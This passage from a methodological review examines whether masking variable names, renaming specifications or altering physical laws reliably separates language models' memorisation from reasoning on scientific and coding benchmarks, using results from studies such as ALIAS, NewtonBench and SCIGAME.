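With 1,000 examples, full blinding reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's correlation from 0.72 to 0.35 on lipophilicity, but only from 0.96 to 0.92 on solubility. The table compares these results with those of a simple program that predicts each value from how often each character occurs in the string. Swapping the symbols doesn't affect this program, because the counts stay the same.

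| Dataset | Gemini 2.5 Pro, level 1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, level 6 | Character counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solubility | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Lipophilicity | 0.72 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| QM7 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.90 |

Busch and colleagues suggest that a score that holds steady under blinding indicates robust reasoning, and that one that drops sharply indicates contamination or shallow heuristics. The last column casts doubt on both interpretations. A program that counts characters can predict solubility almost as well as the blinded Gemini, so Gemini needed very little reasoning about chemistry to keep its score. On lipophilicity, the digit test found no stored values, counting does poorly, and Gemini did much better while it could see which atoms were which. The drop there more likely happened because Gemini could no longer use real chemical knowledge.

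Blinding sometimes improved predictions. Gemini 2.5 Flash's correlation on QM7 rose from 0.06 at level 1 to 0.44 at level 6, far more than chance would explain. Busch and colleagues think that the model had misleading expectations about this property and that blinding stopped these from affecting its predictions. The format of the numbers may also explain much of the gain. The original energies are large and negative, mostly between −500 and −2,500, and without examples the models often answered with the wrong sign or scale. The transformation turns the energies into positive numbers up to 100, and Flash's correlation had already risen by 0.37 at level 4, where the molecules were still readable. Gemini 2.5 Pro also did slightly better with transformed values than with the original ones, whatever the prompt called the property. Transforming numbers to hide them may therefore also make the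 task easier.

### Standard networks in causal discovery

Causal discovery means finding which variables influence which, and the answer is a network of arrows between them. Researchers have long tested their methods on a small set of published networks. One of them, Alarm, uses 37 variables and 46 arrows to describe the monitoring of hospital patients. A model that recognises such a network may be able to recall the arrows without looking at any data.

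Kitson and Constantinou (2026), in *LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery*, combined language models' suggestions with the output of statistical programs on 26 of these networks. They wanted the models to use their knowledge of each field but not their memory of the network, so they gave the variables new but meaningful names. In the Asia network, about lung disease, the variable "asia" became "endemic_travel". They then asked Claude Opus 4.5 to rate, from the masked descriptions, how identifiable each network was on a scale from 0 to 10, where 5 means a plausible identification and 8 a strong match.

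Alarm got a 9. In its explanation, Claude cited the number of variables (37) and the groups related to ventilation and heart rate. For the best-known networks, Claude could even match the new names to the originals.

| What Claude saw | Average rating, original names | Average rating, new names |
|---|---|---|
| Variable names only | 6.2 | 5.1 |
| Names, descriptions and possible values | 7.3 | 6.3 |

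These averages, calculated from the published ratings, show that renaming made the networks only modestly harder to recognise, and that adding descriptions to the new names made them about as recognisable as they were under their original names alone. The effect also varied a great deal between networks. Mildew, a network about crop disease, fell from a rating of 7 to 2 when Claude saw only names, while Barley rose from 4 to 8.

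The new names could also reveal part of the answer. Another Claude model had written them while able to see the true network, and one name described a blood-clotting disorder as "vaccine-induced", which largely reveals one of the network's arrows.

Claude's ratings probably overstate how often a model would recognise a network unprompted, because Claude was looking for a benchmark, whereas the models in the experiment only had to propose causes. A model may also recognise a network without recalling its arrows. Kitson and Constantinou found no significant link between the ratings and the benefit of combining the two methods. The accuracy of the language models alone is a more direct check. It is measured by F1, which balances the share of proposed arrows that are right against the share of true arrows found. The models' average F1 was 0.54 on the six networks that Claude rated 8 or higher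 by name and 0.60 on the twelve it rated 3 or lower. This comparison is rough because the recognisable networks were larger on average, but it doesn't suggest that recognising a network helped much. Claude gave Sachs, a network of proteins, a 9, but the models' F1 on it was only 0.40.

Kitson and Constantinou recommend removing some variables, stripping causal hints from the names and choosing obscure or new networks. Removing variables changes the correct answer, so an evaluator has to work out the new arrows before grading. For example, if X affects Z and Z affects Y, removing Z makes X a direct cause of Y among the remaining variables.

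### Asking for the network directly

A more direct approach is to name the network and ask the model to write it down. Babakov, Reiter and Bugarín Diz (2024) do this in *Scalability of Bayesian Network Structure Elicitation with Large Language Models*, asking first for the variables and then for the arrows. They also ask about two papers that don't exist, which shows what a model produces when it can't have memorised the answer. GPT-4 reproduced the arrows of Alarm and another standard network, Insurance, with an F1 above 0.6, so they excluded both networks.

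Later studies adapted this probe. Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues (2026), in *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*, ran it on 12 models and six networks. They flagged a model if its list of variables was within 15% of the true length and included more than 85% of the real ones. Only five of the 72 model-network pairs met both conditions, all of them on AsiaM, a medical network with seven variables. In a network that small, a model can add one variable and miss another and still be flagged. One of the five, Phi-4, found six of the seven variables but had an F1 of only 0.50 on the arrows, so it may have known what the network was about without remembering the network itself.

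In *Schema-Guided LLM Verification and Conflict Resolution...*, Batool, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested how many variable names GPT-4o could recall from six networks, counting only exact matches. GPT-4o listed all 11 variables from the Sachs network, but at most four from any of the other five. They excluded Sachs from their main results and acknowledge that low recall of names doesn't rule out earlier exposure to the other networks. A model could know the same relations under different variable names.

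Scoring only exact matches can miss clear signs that a model has memorised a network. In *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model-Averaging for Causal Discovery*, Tench and Demeester (2026) asked GPT-5 nano to list the arrows in the Asia network. It left out the variable that combines tuberculosis and lung cancer, and drew arrows from the two diseases straight to that variable's effects. Only four of its eight arrows match exactly, but it had clearly memorised the network. It got two of the 15 arrows in a network about football betting and none in one about property investment. For the Alarm network it returned an empty list, even when told to do its best. An empty list is weak evidence that a model hasn't memorised a network, and this result applies only to GPT-5 nano, since GPT-4 had reproduced much of Alarm two years earlier.

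#### Taking the cues away

Another kind of probe varies what the model reads. In *Bayesian Network Structure Discovery Using Large Language Models* (2025), a model given only the variable names reproduced the Asia network perfectly. Its answers for Alarm needed an average of 43.8 corrections to match the true network, and those for Hailfinder, a network about storms, needed 118.7. A network with no arrows would have needed 46 and 66 corrections, one for each missing arrow. Since the original names should be a good cue for a memorised network, this is fairly strong evidence that the model couldn't recall Alarm or Hailfinder. The perfect score on Asia could come from memory or from ordinary medical knowledge.

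KaPatel, Nikiforova and colleagues (2026), in *DMCD*, used the same idea on a network for a chemical plant, whose published version labels its variables X₁, X₂ and so on. They gave GPT-5.2 only these labels, which would be enough for a model that had memorised the published arrows but useless to one that reasons from meanings. The F1 of their method fell from 0.209 to 0.07, so it had evidently relied on the descriptions. For a dataset of weather-station measurements, they used neutral names and reworded the descriptions. F1 stayed high, at 0.79 compared with 0.75 before. The method therefore didn't need the original wording, but a model can also recognise a network from a paraphrase, as one did with Alarm.

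They also asked GPT-5.2 to complete sentences from the papers that introduced the datasets and to name the paper that each set of variables came from. It failed at both and sometimes named a real but wrong paper. These failures are only partly reassuring, because a model can have learned a network in training without being able to quote the paper or identify the source.

### Checking a mask before trusting it

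These studies suggest a procedure that an evaluator can run before using a mask.

1. **Find known and unseen material.** Collect problems of the same kind that the model has certainly memorised, and others that appeared after its training data ended. Without the mask, the recall test should clearly separate the two. If it doesn't, it can't show that the mask works. For an agent that discovers equations, the known material could be famous formulas such as the pendulum's, and a correct formula after too few readings to determine it would be a sign of recognition.

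2. **Calculate the chance level and use enough items.** With 45 boiling points, the confidence interval at level 6 ran from 7% to 20%, which leaves room for a leak. To get a standard error of 2.5 percentage points around a chance level of 10%, an evaluator needs 144 answers with the right first digit, each for a different compound, because √(0.1 × 0.9/144) = 0.025. Repeating the same question ten times is no substitute for more compounds.

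3. **Mask the known material and let the model answer freely.** In their main experiments, Busch and colleagues told models to average the values of similar molecules. A model that follows this instruction can't report a number it remembers, so they used a simpler prompt to test the masks. Under the original prompt, they detected much less recall. The test should include the strongest model in the evaluation, and the evaluator should repeat it whenever a new model joins.

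4. **Have a strong model try to identify the masked problems.** It should name the source, point to the clues and guess the original variable names. The evaluator should mix in some newly invented problems to see how often the model claims to recognise something that it can't have seen.

5. **Run a simple program on the masked data.** If counting characters or fitting a straight line does as well as the model, a high masked score says little about its ability to learn anything difficult. If a program that ignores names does worse on the masked version than on the original, the mask has changed the problem.

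6. **Remove the clues and test again.** For a network, this can mean dropping variables and working out the new answer. For an equation, it can mean changing the units so that a familiar constant no longer appears. The evaluator should also search the model's written reasoning for correct guesses about the source, and compare its scores on those problems with its scores on the rest. This will miss any recognition that the model doesn't write down.

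## Why masking lowers scores for reasons other than memory

Even when a mask passes all these checks and the model no longer recognises the problem, the masked version is often harder for reasons unrelated to memory. The old names may have given the model useful information, for instance, or the new ones may be easy to mix up, and either would lower the score on a brand-new problem too. Evaluators often treat the usual drop in score after masking as a measure of memorisation, which assumes that both versions are equally hard for a model that has seen neither.

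The masking cost is the fall in score that masking causes even on problems the model has never seen. For a problem that the model may have memorised,

observed fall = loss of recall + masking cost

Comparing masked and unmasked scores shows only the total drop. An evaluator who attributes the whole drop to memorisation assumes that masking lowers scores for no other reason.

### Required names that the task never mentions

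*ALIAS* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption on TLA+, a language engineers use to describe how a system may behave so that they can find design errors before building it. A program called TLC explores every state that a small version of the system can reach and checks that the required properties hold. TLA+ is convenient for studying masks because TLC can confirm that a renamed specification still behaves like the original.

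The study uses 111 tasks from TLA+-Bench, a benchmark whose specifications come from public files on GitHub. In each task, a model reads an English description of a system and writes the specification. Bisharat and colleagues replaced every name the original author had chosen with a random string of the same length, and changed the description to match. They left ordinary words such as "barrier" and "process" in place, so this mask is milder than PhysGym's L4. Even so, Claude Opus 4.8's share of correct answers fell from 28.3% to 18.2%, and GPT-5's fell from 9.2% to 7.0%. The usual interpretation would be that about a third of Claude's correct answers came from memory.

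In one task, renaming makes even a perfect specification fail. The task describes a barrier, which makes a group of processes wait for each other. Each process starts in state "b0" and moves to "b1" in its own time, and once all of them have reached "b1", the barrier sends them back to "b0". The description also asks for a type correctness condition and a barrier property. TLC grades the answer using a configuration file that lists the properties to check by name, here TypeOK and BarrierProperty. The description mentions neither name, but a model can guess TypeOK, which is a TLA+ convention, and BarrierProperty isn't much harder. After renaming, the file lists Octvcq and Bvwcdylhaazalut, which no model could guess and the description still doesn't mention.

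In 78 of the 111 tasks, the file requires at least one such hidden name. On these tasks, Claude's score fell from 11.3% to zero, which accounts for about eight of the ten points it lost overall. On the other 33 tasks, its score fell from 68.5% to 61.2%, a drop that chance could explain.

Replacing random strings with new, meaningful names doesn't solve the problem. On 77 tasks with both versions, Claude scored 20.0% with meaningful names and 19.7% with random strings. It still couldn't know which meaningful name the file required.

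Bisharat and colleagues then graded the same answers by how the specifications behave. Their grader pairs the variables in the reference specification with those in the model's answer, trying up to 60 pairings. It checks that the reference allows everything the answer allows, and vice versa. Without the second check, it could accept a barrier at which no process ever moves. The grader can handle 90 of the tasks.

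| Grading | Tasks | Claude, original | Claude, renamed | GPT-5, original | GPT-5, renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact names | All 111 | 28.3% | 18.2% | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| Exact names | 78 with a hidden name | 11.3% | 0% | 2.3% | 0% |
| Exact names | 90 that both graders cover | 31.8% | 21.3% | – | – |
| Behaviour | 90 that both graders cover | 38.4% | 35.3% | 10.9% | 10.9% |

Grading by behaviour instead of by name reduced the drop in Claude's score from 10.4 points to 3.1 on the same tasks, and the drop in GPT-5's score from 2.4 points to zero. Most of the drop that looked like memorisation therefore came from the grading. For example, all five of Claude's renamed barrier specifications passed when graded by behaviour, after failing when graded by name.

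Some of Claude's remaining loss may be real, since the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.9 to 7.3 points. The new grader also makes mistakes, such as rejecting an answer that uses TRUE and FALSE where the reference uses 1 and 0. Counting every answer that passed only under exact-name grading as correct raises Claude's fall to 5.1 points, but that is too generous because exact-name grading accepts some wrong answers. TLC checks each listed property as the model has defined it, so a model that defines TypeOK as TRUE passes that check whatever its system does. GPT-5 solves only 11% of the tasks, so its score has little room to fall.

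Claude's score fell less on the specifications it seemed to remember best, which is the opposite of what we would expect if memory had caused the fall. To find those specifications, Bisharat and colleagues showed Claude the first 40% of each published file and asked it to continue. In 46 of the 111 cases, its continuation matched the real file for at least 50 tokens in a row. (So did 25 continuations of the renamed copies, which exist nowhere online, because TLA+ files share a lot of standard text.) Claude lost 8.7 points on the 46 tasks and 11.1 points on the rest.

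PhysGym's strictness about rounded constants is a milder version of this grading problem.

### Two copies of a model, trained on opposite halves

Better grading doesn't separate the drop in scores caused by lost recall from the drop masking causes for other reasons, and the training data of Claude and GPT-5 isn't public. Bisharat and colleagues therefore trained models themselves. They randomly divided the tasks into halves of 55 and 56 and further trained two copies of an open model, each on a different half. Both copies also trained on 292 other TLA+ tasks. Every test task was then familiar to one copy and new to the other, so comparing the copies on the same tasks controls for task difficulty.

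Let c be a copy's score on the original version of a task, and r its score on the renamed version. The comparison is a difference-in-differences:

DiD = mean of [ (c − r) for the copy that saw the task − (c − r) for the copy that did not ]

The second fall is how much masking lowers scores for reasons other than memory. Subtracting it from the first fall leaves the part that comes from having trained on the task. Here is an example with invented numbers.

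| Invented example | Original | Renamed | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy that saw the tasks | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| Copy that did not | 45% | 35% | 10 points |

The first copy loses 20 points, but it would have lost 10 of them regardless of memory, so the difference-in-differences (DiD) is 10 points. An evaluator who had only the first row would attribute all 20 points to memory.

This calculation assumes that masking lowers both copies' scores by the same number of points. It might instead lower them by the same proportion. In the example, the second copy keeps 35/45, or 78%, of its score. If the first copy also kept 78%, it would score 47% on the renamed tasks, and memory would explain only the remaining 7 points of its drop. An evaluator should check that the conclusion holds under both assumptions.

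The next table gives the real results, graded by behaviour, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Fall on seen tasks | Fall on unseen tasks | DiD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 8.2 points | 4.9 (2.0 to 8.4) | 3.3 (−0.2 to 7.3) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 4.9 points | 1.3 (−2.0 to 4.9) | 3.6 (−0.9 to 8.2) |

Masking would have caused more than half of Qwen's score drop on the tasks it had seen even if it had never seen them. For Gemma, the drop unrelated to memory is smaller and may be zero. Neither model's difference-in-differences (DiD) is clearly above zero, although training on a task had raised the score on its original version by about 8 points for both models. So even when the researchers knew which tasks a model had trained on, 90 tasks were too few for a renaming test to detect the memory reliably.

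A more sensitive measure, the probability that a model assigns to the reference specification, showed that some memory survives renaming. Training on a task made each token of its specification about 40% more probable to Qwen on average, and about 20% more probable when the names were replaced. By this measure, renaming removed only about half of the memory. The copy of Qwen that had seen a task also scored 4.2 points higher on the renamed version than the copy that had not. A masked score can therefore be too low, because masking also lowers scores for reasons other than memory, and too high, because some memory survives.

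Some of Qwen's 4.9-point fall on unseen tasks could be lost recall, although Bisharat and colleagues write that memory plays no part in it. They are right about the training they gave the models, but the specifications were public, and both copies may have seen them in their original training. The DiD largely cancels the effect of this earlier exposure because the copies share it, but the fall on unseen tasks could still include it.

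The size of the drop from masking is also uncertain. A random string such as Bvwcdylhaazalut takes more tokens to write than an English word, and the Qwen models had to stop after 1,024 tokens, so renaming could have lowered scores by causing more unfinished answers. This doesn't seem to be the explanation, because the drop was larger, at 9.8 points, on the 43 tasks where no answer reached that limit. But when the researchers trained another pair of Qwen copies on the raw files without descriptions, the drop on unseen tasks was only 0.4 points (−3.6 to 4.4). An evaluator therefore can't subtract this study's 4.9 points from another model's result.

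### Renamed episodes from the history of physics

Only the developer of a model such as Claude Opus 4.8 can retrain it. Other evaluators can invent problems the model hasn't seen, then mask both these and the familiar ones. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) includes a small test of this kind.

An OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters was asked which of two proposals reinterprets a theory, meaning that it makes the same predictions with fewer assumptions. The test used five pairs of proposals, three historical and two invented by the researchers. One historical pair compares relativity with Lorentz's aether, the undetectable medium that Einstein's theory made unnecessary. The model judged each pair 12 times with the original names and 12 times with every name replaced. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

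| Episode | Original names | Renamed |
|---|---|---|
| Dark energy or grey dust | 67% | 42% |
| Relativity or the aether | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or twinned crystals | 100% | 50% |
| Two invented episodes | 83% | 25% |
| All five | 87% | 48% |

The paper concludes that on these episodes the model behaves as though it were recalling rather than judging. The invented episodes seriously weaken that conclusion, because accuracy fell furthest on them even though no model could recall them. On the historical episodes, the model went from 32 correct answers out of 36 to 23, a fall of 25 percentage points. On the invented ones, it went from 20 out of 24 to 6, a fall of 58 points. Treating the historical episodes as seen and the invented ones as unseen gives a DiD of −33 points. If memory had caused most of the fall, the DiD should be positive.

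A model that had only lost useful information should guess and be right about half the time. The 25% score is well below that, which suggests that the renaming also added misleading cues that made the wrong proposal look better.

With only two invented episodes, one badly worded question could produce this result, and asking it twelve times adds little evidence. Memory may still have helped with quasicrystals, where accuracy fell from 100% to chance. The mask probably failed for relativity, where the paper attributes the perfect score to the factor (1 − v²)^(−1/2), which anyone who has studied relativity will recognise whatever the variables are called. Withholding the statistics on how well each proposal fitted the data made little difference, with 53% correct overall.

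### Programs without meaningful names

Renaming a program's variables doesn't change how a computer runs it. In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) asked four language models to predict the output of programs. They expected renaming to have no effect if the models really followed the code. They used 37 examples from ClassEval, a set of Python classes with descriptive names, and 96 solutions to programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench. The table shows their results averaged over the four models.

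| Names in the program | ClassEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.1% | 90.4% |
| Neutral, such as var1 | 81.4% | 83.5% |
| Strings of look-alike characters | 75.8% | 76.3% |
| Words from another field | 83.3% | 81.1% |
| Words that suggest the wrong behaviour | 81.1% | 87.2% |

Le and colleagues interpret the drops in score as a sign that names give a model access to memorised outputs. They also tested this directly by giving each program a new input with a different correct output, then counting how often a model answered with the old output. On LiveCodeBench with the original names, GPT-4o did this 13 times and Llama 4 Maverick nine times. This is good evidence that the models had memorised some answers.

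The same test suggests that recall caused only a small part of the fall in accuracy.

| Model, on LiveCodeBench | Names | Old outputs repeated | Accuracy on the usual inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Original | 13 | 82.9% |
| | Look-alike | 5 | 68.7% |
| | Misleading | 2 | 82.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Original | 9 | 80.2% |
| | Look-alike | 5 | 56.4% |
| | Misleading | 3 | 75.5% |

Misleading names suppressed recall more than look-alike names did, but they lowered accuracy far less. If lost recall had caused the drops in accuracy, misleading names would have caused the larger drop. DeepSeek V3 never repeated an old output on LiveCodeBench, yet it still lost 7.5 points with look-alike names. More likely, a model that has to follow several variables through a program loses track of them when their names are nearly identical, as a person would.

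Names can also contain much of the answer. When Le and colleagues asked GPT-4o to summarise a program's purpose, it recognised a Minesweeper game from names such as MinesweeperGame and check_won. With the names hidden, it described the code line by line and never mentioned the game. Its score for summarising whole classes fell from 87.3 to 58.7 out of 100. On the contest solutions, where a typical variable name has about two letters, its score fell only from 73.4 to 70.1. The drop was larger where the names were more informative, and the loss of that information can explain the difference without memorisation.

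Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, found a similar pattern when models had to infer a variable's type. The variable's name mattered less when the surrounding code was enough to determine the type. When they gave programs the names from an unrelated program, the models' answers often moved towards what the unrelated program did. An evaluator who wants to measure what names contribute should therefore use neutral names that are easy to tell apart.

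### People facing the same masks

Results from people give some idea of how much masking would lower the scores of a reasoner who has not memorised the test. When the test uses programs, the drop can be small. Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, report results from an earlier study in which 50 computer-science students predicted the outputs of short programs. Replacing the names with uninformative ones lowered the students' accuracy only from 40.5% to 38.7%. Beginners' accuracy fell from 34.2% to 26.7%, while that of the most experienced students rose from 40.5% to 44.0%. These groups were small, so the difference between them may be due to chance, but it makes sense that beginners would rely more on names.

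Finding a law from unlabelled numbers is much harder. Qin and Simon (1990), in *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes*, gave 14 people the planets' distances from the Sun and the times they take to orbit it, without saying what the numbers were. Kepler had found in equivalent data that the time grows as the distance to the power 3/2. Jupiter, for example, is 5.2 times as far from the Sun as Earth, and 5.2 to the power 3/2 is 11.9, the length of Jupiter's year in Earth years. Four of the 14 found this law and a fifth came very close. They mostly searched by trying one type of function after another.

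The numbers were sufficient to find Kepler's law, but most of the capable participants still failed. Someone who remembered the law and saw the word "planet" could have written down the answer, but the study had no group with labelled data, so it didn't measure how much the labels would have helped. An agent that fails on masked data may likewise just be bad at finding the pattern, so its failure isn't evidence that it would have recalled the answer if the data had been labelled.

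In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) compared masked and unmasked versions of a game they had designed. The player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and an angry pink creature, and has to fetch a key before opening a door. Nobody explained the rules to the players. A different group of 120 people played each version, and the versions described below all had the same layout and shortest route.

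| What the player saw | Average time | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Normal objects | 1.8 minutes | 3.3 |
| Objects drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 minutes | 11.1 |
| Objects with swapped meanings, such as spikes drawn as ice cream | 6.1 minutes | 13.7 |
| Plain blocks, with decoy blocks everywhere else | 7.7 minutes | 20.2 |
| All visual clues about objects hidden | 20 minutes | 40 |

The players couldn't have memorised this game, because the researchers had just made it, but they had general knowledge, such as that keys open doors and spikes are dangerous. Drawing the objects as plain blocks, which is like using neutral variable names, slowed the players by 2.5 minutes. Swapping the objects' meanings, which is like using misleading names, added another 1.8 minutes. Players also explored differently without the pictures. Nearly everyone reached the key before the door in the normal game,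 but only 42 of 120 did when both were plain blocks. They no longer had a reason to look in the right place, much as the agents in the mirror problem no longer had a reason to try enormous energies.

The disguised games might also have been harder simply because the screen was more confusing. To check, Dubey and colleagues trained a program with no prior knowledge of keys or ladders on a smaller game with similar disguises. Plain blocks and decoys made no significant difference to its performance, which suggests that people slowed down because they could no longer use what they knew. But the program needed nearly twice as many moves when the platforms and ladders no longer looked alike, so that disguise made the game harder even for a player without human knowledge. The researchers think this is because the program's image-processing network has a built-in tendency to treat similar-looking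 things alike.

Prior knowledge doesn't always help, so masking can sometimes raise scores. In another of their games, a robot could walk to a princess or explore space that looked empty but contained hidden rewards. Thirty people assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward. If the princess had been a plain block, the players would probably have explored more and scored higher.

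## Changing the law so that remembered answers are wrong

An evaluator can leave the text unmasked and change the physics instead. The agent still reads about masses, distances and gravity, but the simulator computes the force from a counterfactual law, a relation deliberately altered so that the familiar formula gives wrong predictions.

Unlike masking, which weakens an agent's prior, a counterfactual law leaves the prior strong but makes it wrong. The swapped names in Ma and colleagues' beam test created the same conflict by changing the labels instead of the law. Under a changed law, recall and derivation from standard theory both give a wrong answer, so an agent that finds the altered formula almost certainly got the changed part from its experimental readings. A failure is harder to interpret, because the agent may have kept to the familiar law or found the new one too difficult.

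### Gravity with a changed exponent

In Newton's law of gravity, the force between two masses is F = G·m₁m₂/r², where r is the distance between them. One altered version is F = G′·m₁m₂/r^1.5. The table compares the two laws with the masses and constants all set to 1.

| Distance | Newton's law | Altered law | Altered ÷ Newton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.354 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 0.125 | 2 |
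| 10 | 0.01 | 0.0316 | 3.16 |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 10 |

An agent that varies only the masses will never notice the change, because doubling a mass doubles the force under both laws. A single reading at a new distance doesn't help either if the agent doesn't know the constant. At a distance of 4, the altered law gives the same force as Newton's law with a constant twice as large. The agent needs readings at two distances with the same masses. If the force falls as some power n of the distance, then

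n = log(F₁/F₂) / log(r₂/r₁)

When the distance increases from 1 to 4, the altered force falls to an eighth of its original value. Under Newton's law it would fall to a sixteenth. The altered exponent is therefore n = log 8 / log 4 = 1.5.

GPT-4.1 solved this problem in *NewtonBench*, a benchmark of altered laws. It divided each measured force by Newton's prediction and got ratios such as 1, 1.414, 3.162 and 31.622, which are the square roots of 1, 2, 10 and 1,000. It then used Python to try 71 exponents and found that 1.5 fitted best. An altered law contradicts only part of what a model knows, and the rest can still be useful. Here, GPT-4.1 already had the right variables from Newton's law and only had to correct one exponent.

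Some alterations change more of the physics. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) replaces F = ma with F = mv, so a constant force produces a constant speed instead of a constant acceleration. The model has to work out the rules from 12 written observations, and it may not use words such as "velocity" or "mass".

### How NewtonBench builds 324 tasks

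Zheng, Tam and colleagues (2025) built *NewtonBench* from 12 well-known laws, which they altered step by step by replacing operators or numbers. They made one or two changes for an easy version, then one or two more for a medium version and again for a hard one. In one series, the exponent of distance in the law of gravity first becomes 1.5. The product of the masses is then squared, and finally a sum replaces the product, which gives G′(m₁ + m₂)²/r^1.5. Three such series for each law produce 108 altered laws. The units of the constant change to keep each equation consistent, so dimensional analysis can't reveal the new exponents.

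Each altered law appears alone, in a simple system and in a complex system, for a total of 324 tasks. In the simple system for the speed of sound, the agent sends a pulse towards a wall at distance d, receives the echo time t = 2d/v, and has to calculate the speed v, which it can't measure directly. The agent gets ten rounds with up to 20 experiments each, and the readings contain no noise. The grader is less strict than PhysGym's because it ignores the values of physical constants, but exponents must be exact.

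| Model | Law alone, easy | Law alone, hard | Complex system, easy | Complex system, hard | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.3% | 87.5% | 72.9% | 40.3% | 75.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.5% | 69.4% | 62.5% | 16.7% | 65.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93.1% | 40.3% | 41.0% | 5.6% | 50.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 16.7% | 1.4% | 6.9% | 0.7% | 5.8% |

All eight models that reason before answering found between 74% and 97% of the easy laws when these were tested on their own. Knowing the textbook law was therefore not much of an obstacle when the change was small and the agent could run up to 200 experiments. Scores fell as the laws and systems became more complicated. For GPT-5, putting the hard laws into complex systems cut the success rate by more than half. The laws were the same, so their familiarity does not explain this drop.

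Zheng and colleagues also tested three models without data. None found any of the altered laws, even when told that the law had been changed. By contrast, GPT-4.1 got 35% of Shojaee and colleagues' rearranged equations right without data. Altering a law blocks recall much better than rearranging it to solve for a different variable.

One failed run shows a prior overriding the evidence. The familiar formula for heat is Q = mcΔT, where m is mass, c is specific heat and ΔT is temperature change, but in this task Q grows with c to the power 2.5. Without Python, Gemini 2.5 Flash found the exponent after noticing that doubling c multiplied the heat by about 5.7. When it had Python, it tested variants such as c² and ΔT² and rejected them all. It then submitted mcΔT as the most "universally recognized form", even though its own readings had already contradicted that formula. Access to Python lowered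 Flash's overall score from 50.6% to 40.9%. Zheng and colleagues suspect that having Python leads strong models to refine a mediocre formula instead of looking for a better one. Counting how many failed runs end with the unaltered law would show how often this happens.

Every law in the benchmark is altered, so we can't tell from its scores how much the alteration lowers performance. Measuring that would require running the same tasks with the original laws.

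### Paired original and altered laws

*SCIGAME* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) pairs each original relation with an altered version that has the same inputs, allowed ranges and outputs. Its historical collection has 20 classic relations, such as Boyle's law for gases and the pendulum formula. A second collection has 24 relations from papers published between 30 April and 15 September 2026, after the reported training cutoffs of the nine models tested.

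There are two kinds of task. In identification, the agent receives a formula that blends the two candidate laws:

G(x; s) = (1 − s)·g(x) + s·g′(x)

Here g is the original law and g′ is the altered one. The simulator uses s = 0 or s = 1, and the agent has to work out which. In discovery, the agent gets no candidate laws and has to write the formula itself.

Zhao and colleagues ran every task under three protocols. In the first, the agent gets no observations. In the second, it is given four. In the third, it chooses its own experiments one at a time, and it must state at least two hypotheses and predict each experiment's result under every hypothesis. It may submit an answer only once its confidence in one hypothesis reaches a set threshold.

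Under the weak standard, an answer succeeds if all its predictions for unseen inputs are within a set tolerance. The strict standard also requires the formula to match the true one exactly. When models had to discover laws from supplied observations, Zhao and colleagues report average strict success of 58.6% on historical laws and 0% on their altered versions. For recent laws, they report 21.3% on the originals and 8.9% on the altered versions. These averages don't match their results for individual models, and 21.3% can't be right because no model scored above 20.8%. The next table therefore uses averages calculated from the individual results.

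| Laws, open discovery | No observations, weak | Four supplied, weak | Four supplied, strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical, original | 49.1% | 83.5% | 52.4% |
| Historical, altered | 0% | 13.7% | 0% |
| Recent, original | 11.0% | 52.5% | 17.0% |
| Recent, altered | 0% | 25.8% | 8.6% |

When given no observations, the models made accurate predictions for about half of the original historical laws and none of the altered ones, so the alterations make remembered answers wrong.

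The strict standard appears to reject many good answers. When GPT-6 Astra chose its own experiments in the identification tasks on recent original laws, its predictions were accurate in 97.2% of runs, but only 48.6% of runs passed the strict standard. The correct formula was in the prompt, and the agent only had to set s to zero. As in PhysGym, the grading may have rejected formulas that were only rewritten or rounded. Scores on the weak standard better reflect what the models learned, although an agent can earn them with a flexible curve that happens to fit.

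### Familiar priors or harder formulas

Zhao and colleagues suggest that familiar priors may keep models from accepting altered laws. The results on historical laws fit this explanation, since weak success drops from 83.5% to 13.7% when the laws are altered. But weak success also halves on recent laws, which the models can't have memorised. The models may still have had some expectations about these recent laws, but they predicted only 11% of them accurately from the description alone, which is too few to make a strong prior the obvious cause of the fall on recent laws.

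The altered formulas are also harder to determine from four observations. For each historical law, Zhao and colleagues list three changes, which apparently apply together. For the pendulum, the period now depends on the mass of the bob, the formula has an additional power of 1.2, and length and mass interact. The original formula is a product of powers of length, mass and release angle, so four well-chosen readings can determine its constant and three exponents. An interaction adds at least one more unknown, so four readings are no longer enough, regardless of what the agent believes about pendulums.

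Most of the recent laws have only one or two changes. One of them gives the temperature at which a mineral deep in the Earth changes its structure, T = 533 + 2.4P, where P is the pressure in gigapascals. The altered version replaces this line with a parabola that crosses it at 36 and 124 gigapascals, the ends of the allowed range. At 80 gigapascals, the original law gives 725 kelvin and the altered one about 672. A parabola has three coefficients, so four readings at different pressures are enough to determine it. The larger fall on historical laws may therefore come from their having more changes rather than from familiarity.

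The identification tasks help to separate the two explanations because the agent doesn't have to find a formula. With four supplied observations, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra met the weak standard on 95% to 100% of the altered historical laws. These models readily accepted an unfamiliar law when it was offered and the data supported it, so their trouble in open discovery was mainly in finding the law.

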